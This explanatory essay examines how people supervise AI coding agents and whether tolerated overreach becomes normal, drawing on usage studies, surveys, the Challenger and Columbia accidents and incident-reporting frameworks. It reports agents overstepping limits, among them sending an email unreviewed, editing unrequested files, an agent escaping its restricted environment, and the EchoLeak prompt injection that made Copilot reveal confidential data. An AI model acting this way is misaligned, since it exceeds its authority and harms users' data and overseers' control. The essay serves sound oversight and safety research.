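Usage records do not rely on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

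More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions probably comes from automatic approval itself. A user who sees a bad command in a permission prompt can refuse it there, whereas a user on auto-approve can stop it only by interrupting. As users gain experience, auto-approve use doubles from 20% to 40%, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns. If the move to auto-approve explained the whole rise, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approve. That gap is so large that something else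 probably changed too. Experienced users may give agents harder tasks that need more correction, or they may be better at spotting when to step in.

Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three of the five most common reasons were that users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have concerned overreach, but interruptions as a whole do not measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

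The rise in auto-approval also may not mean that anyone became more trusting. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always use auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share of users on auto-approve will rise from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed their behaviour. People who like to work quickly could well be the ones who use auto-approve and complete more sessions. Others may have always wanted the agent to work more independently but needed time to find the setting.

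Many users probably gave agents more authority as they gained experience, but Anthropic's analysis doesn't identify which users had suffered a mishap. It therefore can't show whether mishaps slowed this change, sped it up or made no difference. Most users may have experienced little lasting damage. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email, appeared irreversible.

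### Sessions that developers chose to share

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who used a tool that publishes their agent logs alongside their code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic compared people with different amounts of experience, while Baumann and colleagues followed the whole group over calendar time. If new users kept joining, the group's average experience might hardly have changed even as individuals gained experience. Better agents could also have reduced the need to interrupt while harder tasks increased it. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude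 Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Developers in *SWE-chat* were also relying on agents more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by late summer. Users in these sessions still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in nearly half of their messages, about as often as users who wrote more of the code themselves. The exact level is uncertain because the language model that identified these objections agreed with human readers on 79% of a test sample and counted changes of mind as objections.

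Users who object often, for example to a button's colour, can still miss security vulnerabilities. An automated scanner found that code the agent had written almost alone introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

Users may have paid especially close attention to plans. The agent's last step was a request to move from planning to action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, although such requests made up only 0.1% of all its steps. This is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code and suggests that users prefer to step in before the work starts.

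*SWE-chat* is least informative about the worst failures, because logs are never published when a developer abandons an agent's work entirely. The data could therefore miss a programmer who lost a day's work and stopped using the agent. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero. As with Anthropic's records, no analysis compares the same users before and after a mishap.

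### Errors that did not change anything

Interviews can show why people keep using AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, and all the main participants used a chatbot every day. Researchers visited them at home or at work in spring 2025, after most had recorded video diaries of their AI use.

Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, so she made the presentation herself. She never considered giving up the chatbot, because losing one evening mattered little to her compared with the benefit of using AI, which she believed had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

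Another participant, a salesman called Teddy, considered the risk worth taking if errors were rare and he expected their impact to be low. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, he switched to a competitor.

Both reactions are compatible with a realistic view of the risk. People who feel that AI has made them more capable can keep using it after an error without deciding the error was harmless, and many interviewees had serious worries about AI. Lila, by contrast, kept revising her work emails and blamed herself for the wasted time. A user who responds like that might not see a mishap as the agent's fault.

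The study's participants were using chatbots before agents were widespread, and a false answer usually does no damage until someone acts on it. Rhonda had time to make her own slides, but she could not have taken back an unfinished version that an agent had already sent to the investors. The study also recruited daily users, so it has the same survivorship problem as the survey of failures.

### An email sent without a preview

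In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched people react to an agent's unwelcome actions as they happened. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks. In the second task, the agent was supposed to write and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without first showing it to the student. After each task, the students rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

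| Task, in order | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was acceptable. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept the quality of an agent's work but regret that it acted without their authorization.

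Whether the agent overreached by sending the email is debatable, since that was part of the task. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have paused for a review. People can thus think they have authorized less than they actually asked for. The agent overreached more clearly in the fourth task, when it saved a schedule as a new file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

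The ratings suggest that the email mishap made students cautious about one kind of action rather than about the agent in general. In the next task, their trust returned to its earlier level, and their wish for approval fell slightly below where it had started. If they had become warier of the agent in general, they should have trusted it less and wanted more say. After the session, they still strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions, with an average of 4.60 out of 5.

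The design can't confirm this. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the third was only a request for advice, which carries less risk than sending an email. No group skipped the email, so it is unknown whether trust would have risen further without it. The students also knew that the email went to a test account.

### Developers who approve what they have not understood

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Their reason was to save time, not that they believed the code was safe, and 46% feared being held accountable for code they did not fully understand or no longer considered their own.

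Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or accessing the internet, without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the survey, Wu and colleagues also asked developers whether they knew of security or privacy incidents, or worrying practices, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited.

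Other explanations for this result are more likely than incidents making people careless. A developer who approves actions without looking is likely to run into more incidents, and one who follows news about agents closely may also be more enthusiastic about using them. Many of the incidents may have happened to other people. The survey asked about everything at once, so it can't show whether the incidents or the carelessness came first. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that knowing about incidents is enough to make developers check each action.

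Experiencing a particular problem with an agent may affect which safeguards people want more than how cautious they are overall. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested were more likely to want it to check in when it departed from its plan (59% compared with 34%). Those who had stepped in over excessive time or cost were more likely to want a warning about these (63% compared with 20%). However, people who want check-ins may not read them, and the study found no such link for risky commands.

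How much independence developers gave agents varied far more from person to person than between activities such as testing and planning. The students, however, distinguished sharply between tasks. This may be because a developer can usually inspect an agent's code before releasing it, whatever the activity, but nobody can take back a sent email. Because developers differed so much from one another, a mishap could affect two users doing the same work very differently, and an average across users could hide both reactions.

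### Following users through a mishap

None of these studies follows the same users from before a mishap until well after it. Pochampally and colleagues call for longer-term research on whether delegation regret fades with experience. Researchers would need to start tracking people when they first use an agent, keep in touch with those who stop, and record both how much authority each person grants and what they say about the risk.

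Companies that make agents already hold some of the records needed to study this. Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions, so it could find users who restored a deleted file or reversed an agent's changes, and compare their permission settings in the weeks before and after. It could also match them with similar users who did neither.

Even a careful match could mislead, because mishaps don't happen at random. A programmer who normally gives an agent access to one folder might open up a whole server during a busy week, and the agent might delete something that week. If the rush ends and the programmer goes back to one folder the next week, the records will show a sharp drop in the agent's access after the mishap, even though the drop would have happened without it.

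An experiment could avoid this by assigning mishaps at random. Participants would do their ordinary work with an agent on a protected copy of their files. In one group, the agent would delete a backed-up folder that it had no reason to touch. A second group would have the same mishap but also learn what would have been lost without the backup. A third group would have no staged mishap. Participants would have to agree in advance to work with an agent that might misbehave, which could make them more watchful than usual, but this would apply to every group.

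Researchers could measure how carefully users check an agent's work by planting harmless faults in it. If users who haven't had a mishap catch 40% of the faults, a study with one fault per person would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those who have. With ten faults per person, about 110 people per group would be enough if each person's results were only moderately correlated (0.2). Spreading the faults over several months would also show how quickly any extra care wore off.

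People who quit using an agent would be as informative as those who stayed. If the users worst affected by mishaps left and everyone else carried on as before, the remaining group would look more relaxed even though no one in it had changed. Interviews with those who left could establish whether they quit because of the mishap or because they had found little use for the agent.

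## How does tolerated overreach become normal in a group?

People who use agents at work rarely decide alone how much overreach to tolerate. They see which mishaps their colleagues dismiss, and a newcomer may mistake the team's habits for its rules. In this way, a group can come to accept behavior that most of its members would have refused at the start.

The best-known account of such a change comes from spaceflight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal.

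### The O-rings

Two booster rockets helped lift each Space Shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping. According to the design, the gas should never have damaged the rings, but on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, it did.

Vaughan summarizes what followed as a cycle in an essay for NASA (2006). Engineers noticed the damage, examined it and calculated how much erosion the joint could survive. The damage was within that limit, so NASA formally accepted the risk and launched again. The Shuttle returned safely. When another ring eroded, engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed no erosion.

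The evidence rarely looked alarming as it came in. Flights without erosion often followed a flight with it, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Later, erosion became so common that it seemed normal for the joint. It occurred on seven of nine flights in the year before the Challenger accident, according to Vaughan's testimony in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003).

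The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a Shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the backup ring. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), flights continued because the erosion was within past experience, the backup ring was undamaged, and engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. They knew they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but nobody treated the tests as urgent.

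A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder than for any earlier flight. The evening before, 34 people in three places discussed by telephone whether to go ahead. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against it. But they had no test results to support them, and managers asked them to prove that launching was unsafe, although the normal rule was to prove it was safe. The company withdrew its objection. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

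The Shuttle had by then flown 24 times without a loss, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there was a 29% chance that all 24 would be safe. The rings had also not been exposed on any of those flights to the cold that Challenger faced.

### Following the rules

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared launching Shuttles with known problems to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison because a Russian roulette player knows that the next shot may kill. In her account, NASA's staff did not knowingly gamble. They analysed each incident and presented it to a four-level review before launch. She writes in the NASA essay that, "having followed all the rules", they were convinced they had done everything possible for safety.

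According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. People were therefore following the rules even though the rings violated the design. A team that uses agents could do the same by writing an exception into its policy each time an agent breaks it. The team would then be in full compliance, but the policy would no longer forbid much.

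NASA halted flights, sometimes for months, to repair faults that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The O-rings got less attention because the danger was ambiguous, and tight budgets and launch schedules left little time to study a problem that the Shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior officials and safety staff also depended on the project engineers for information, so once the engineers had classified a problem as minor, everyone above them heard that judgment. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy".

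The same could happen in a company where each employee treats an agent's mishap as a one-off. Suppose 50 employees each see one overreach a year, and each overreach has a 2% chance of doing serious damage. Employees who see no damage may reasonably think their own case too small to report, but the company has a 64% chance of at least one serious incident a year. A manager who hears only that the work got done cannot know this.

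### Foam strikes

In 2003, NASA lost the Shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven during re-entry. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The design did not allow foam strikes, just as it had not allowed O-ring erosion, but foam had damaged the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight. NASA had always expected to replace some tiles after each mission and had budgeted for it, so it treated the foam as a maintenance problem from the beginning.

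After Challenger, NASA introduced the label "in-family" for problems within its past experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. NASA gave foam strikes this label. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the label "a strange term indeed" for a violation of the Shuttle's requirements.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. It was the first known foam loss from that area of the tank in ten years, but managers gave it a lower status than earlier losses of the same kind. They first set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. NASA never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get satellite images of the damage, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed protocol.

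Before the Challenger accident, worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no comparable series about the foam that struck Columbia. A team that used the number of complaints to judge whether it was tolerating too much risk would therefore have worried less about the foam than about the O-rings, even though NASA had treated the foam as routine for longer.

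The Columbia accident also shows that an organization can tighten its rules after a disaster and still slip back. NASA created a safety office at its headquarters after the 1986 accident, but never gave it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. Budget cuts and a demanding schedule for the International Space Station undid other reforms. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how weak concern about unexpected behaviour and a silent safety programme had returned by the eve of the second accident. Homeowners dropped their flood insurance within nine years of a flood. NASA slipped back over 17 years and 87 successful flights, even though it had many more people whose job was to remember.

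### Was it culture or power?

The presidential commission put more of the blame on managers than Vaughan does. It concluded that NASA had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time", and that managers had failed to pass concerns upwards. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow saw Challenger as a case of managers exercising power over engineers, and thought Vaughan's cultural explanation obscured this.

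The telephone conference gives some support to Perrow's objection, because the engineers who knew most about the joint still saw a danger and lost the argument. The Board, whose chapter on the two accidents Vaughan largely wrote, also concedes that not all engineers shared the dominant view in the months before Challenger. "Nobody knowingly gambled" may therefore describe the managers better than the people who tried to stop them. But Vaughan also counts hierarchy and deadlines among the causes, so she and Perrow differ partly in emphasis.

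The difference matters for prevention. A team that has lost sight of its standard might recover if someone reminds it of the original. But a reminder will do little if a manager is overruling people who already see the danger. Those people need the authority to stop the work.

Another weakness is that both cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Organizations tolerate many small departures from their standards. Most of these probably never hurt anyone, and sociologists rarely study them at length. The two Shuttle accidents can show how normalization happens, but not how often it ends badly. Someone who notices a team tolerating a deviation can't infer from these accidents that the team is heading for disaster.

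### Rehberger's warning about AI

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted and endorsed it in a post with the same title (Willison, 2025).

Rehberger points out that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in something they read, such as a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection). Companies still let these models' output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

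His point about attacks is the most persuasive, because a clean record is weak evidence about conditions it doesn't include. None of the Shuttle's 24 earlier flights launched in weather as cold as Challenger's final launch. Similarly, an agent that has correctly handled 10,000 ordinary emails hasn't been tested on one written to deceive it, and another 10,000 ordinary emails would add little evidence about how it would handle one.

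It is harder to show that companies are drifting. A company that gives its agents more freedom this year than last may have become less careful, or its agents and safeguards may have improved. Telling these apart would require records of what the company originally required, what it now accepts and why it changed.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January 2026), Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people at risk. He runs agents with almost unlimited control of his computer, and each time nothing goes wrong he thinks, "oh, it's fine". He also admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and it never happens. Willison's posts tagged "coding-agents" record that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its restricted environment and accidentally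 attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, though this was not the prompt injection attack he had predicted.

Failed predictions are a problem for this argument because they may mean that the danger is smaller than Willison thought. They may also mean that everybody has been lucky. According to the theory, people will relax in either case, so their relaxing doesn't show which explanation is right.

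### Whose standard is it?

The comparison between Shuttles and agents holds in some respects and not in others.

| | Space Shuttle | AI agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | Written down: no O-ring erosion, no foam strikes | Sometimes a company policy, often only an expectation |
| Who can change it | NASA, through formal reviews | The agent's developer, the employer or the user |
| What departs from it | Hardware | The agent, the person who should be checking it, or both |
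| Reliability over time | Erosion grew more frequent | Agents have improved, often within months |

Many teams have never decided whether an agent may, for example, edit files outside its task. If such a team lets the first case pass, it is setting a standard. That may be unwise, but it isn't normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense, because the team had no earlier standard to deviate from. To correct it, the team would have to write a rule, whereas NASA's engineers could have gone back to the specification.

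If a group has a standard, several parties may be able to change it. A developer can change a product's default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A team's agents may then stop asking about some things, even though nobody on the team has become more tolerant. If the team's policy assumed that a person would approve each action, its practice no longer matches its policy, and nobody decided that it should change.

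It also matters whether the agent or its reviewer is departing from the standard. An agent that repeatedly exceeds its instructions resembles the O-ring, a component that behaved outside its specification and had the specification redefined around it. A reviewer who signs off code without reading it is closer to the everyday idea of breaking a rule. A company might have reliable agents that nobody checks, while another has agents that often exceed their instructions but are checked carefully. A count of mishaps alone would make the first company look safer than it may be.

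In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) says that as coding agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reading every line they write, even in software that other people will use. He compares this to working in a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code unless something broke. The comparison still makes him uneasy, because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" in his behaviour, because each time the agent succeeds without his monitoring, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

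A user may also be right to review an agent's changes less. Suppose a review takes 6 minutes and catches 70% of faults, and a missed fault wastes 10 hours. If 5% of changes contain a fault, a review saves 21 minutes on average, well over the 6 it takes. If better agents bring the rate down to 0.5%, it saves only about 2 minutes and is no longer worth doing. But people tend to give better agents more important work. If a missed fault now wastes 100 hours, a review saves 21 minutes again, and the user has no reason to check less than before.

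### Drift and deliberate change

A group can be right to relax a rule deliberately. Drift differs because the group ends up with a standard it never chose.

Imagine a team whose agent is supposed to change only the files a task requires. One day it changes five others, harmlessly, and the team lets it pass. From then on, people object only if the number of extra files is more than a fifth higher than the most they have accepted. The next case involves six files, then seven, and after ten such steps the team is accepting 22. Nobody proposed letting the agent change 22 files it had no reason to touch, and the team might well have refused if someone had. If people had kept comparing each case with the original rule, they would have had to discuss the extra changes the first time.

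Paperwork alone doesn't prevent this. NASA analysed every incident and recorded every acceptance, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the organization had tolerated the foam "without sufficient engineering justification". The Board's complaint about both the foam and the O-rings was that engineers understood what was happening but never why. They could measure the O-ring erosion and show that the joint had survived it, but they couldn't tell from this what conditions would make it worse.

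A team that wants to relax a rule for an agent should therefore explain why the overreach occurs and what limits the damage. "It has edited extra files 40 times and nothing broke" is the kind of reasoning NASA used. "It edits extra files when a shared function changes, and it has no access to anything we can't restore" is better because someone can test both claims. The team should also say which work the new rule covers and what would lead them to restore the old one.

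A claim that the agent has become reliable enough also needs evidence, and a group can collect far more of it than one person. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of changes contain a fault, reviewers would have to check about 600 changes and find no faults, or about 850 if they catch only 70% of faults. One developer might need months to do this. Twenty developers could check 600 changes by reviewing 30 each, as long as they recorded their findings and finished these checks before they stopped reviewing.

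### Amazon's outages

Incidents can also push a company towards stricter control. In March 2026, Amazon held what Nolan describes as a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages of its website and app. Amazon called it a regular weekly operations meeting. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error" to have a wider impact than it should have. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The *Financial Times* also reported an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December,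 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon attributed that to user error as well.

These explanations may be compatible. An engineer who gives an agent too much access has made an error, but the agent still made the damaging change. Grigorev lost his database in much the same way, and he too blamed himself. The company's explanation also points to a useful remedy, because a system that limits how far an engineer's mistake can spread will also limit an agent's.

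How a company labels an incident affects what it can learn from it. If it files incidents only under "user error", nobody will be able to count later how many involved an agent. Labelling them as AI incidents would be just as misleading if AI had nothing to do with them. The company could avoid both problems by recording separately whether an agent took part and whether it caused the failure.

Amazon's meeting is only modest evidence against normalization. Customers noticed the outages, so they weren't harmless mishaps, and NASA also acted on faults that obviously threatened a flight. A response to a harmless mishap would be stronger evidence. Nolan's article also doesn't report that Amazon tightened any rules as a result of the meeting.

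### Learning from events that did no harm

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have long been able to report unsafe events to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally doesn't punish people for unintentional mistakes that they report promptly. People who come close to an accident can therefore describe it at little risk to themselves. Employees have more reason to keep quiet about an agent's mishap if they expect it to count against them at their next appraisal.

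Reporting a near miss does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

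Groups, like individuals, respond to a near miss according to whether they notice how close the harm came. That is not encouraging for agent users, because a deleted folder that has been restored looks more like a nuisance than a warning. Unless somebody works out and records what could have happened, a reporting system will collect hundreds of reports of restored folders and nobody will act on them.

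*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to know about an incident. It borrows from aviation methods that trace an accident from the final error back to working conditions, supervision and the organization. For agents, it proposes examining how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and the step where it went wrong, such as overlooking a file or misunderstanding a request. The framework applies to incidents that led to harm and to hazards, which are events that could plausibly have done so.

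Ana's deleted photographs show why this takes more than a user's account. Her agent may have misread a vague instruction, it may have had access to folders it didn't need, or a recent update may have changed its behaviour. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and all three produce the same empty folder. Ezell and colleagues ask for records that would separate them:

| Record | What it could reveal about Ana's deletion |
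|---|---|
| Activity log: instructions, the model's written reasoning, commands and results | Whether the agent took the photographs for temporary files |
| System documentation: exact version, settings and recent changes | Whether an update had altered how it handles deletions |
| Tool information: what each tool could do, how the agent got access, any errors | Whether it needed permission to delete outside the temporary folder |

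The log is the most revealing of these and the most sensitive, since it may contain private messages or passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a report include an edited version and that the developer keep the full one for investigators. They also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept logs of inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That would have been long enough for the null byte, which its user noticed within days, but not for the overpriced database, which a developer discovered after six months. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. Because some mishaps surface slowly, there is also a reason to keep logs for longer when agents set up anything with a recurring bill.

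Microsoft's response to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, shows that a company can act on a warning before a disaster. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. The researchers who found the flaw named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it. But the public notices don't explain exactly why Copilot followed the hidden instructions, so other companies can learn less from the case than Microsoft can.

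Sharing such details more widely is currently difficult. Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure, dedicated channel exists for detailed reports about agents, and that companies are unsure what legal liability they take on by filing one. Regulators may also lack the expertise to investigate. European rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a harmless overreach would not normally qualify.

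A single company can do a smaller version of this without waiting for regulators. It could ask employees to record each overreach, what the agent had access to and what prevented the harm, and then compare all the entries with its original policy. The manager of the 50 employees, who each see one overreach a year, would then see all 50.
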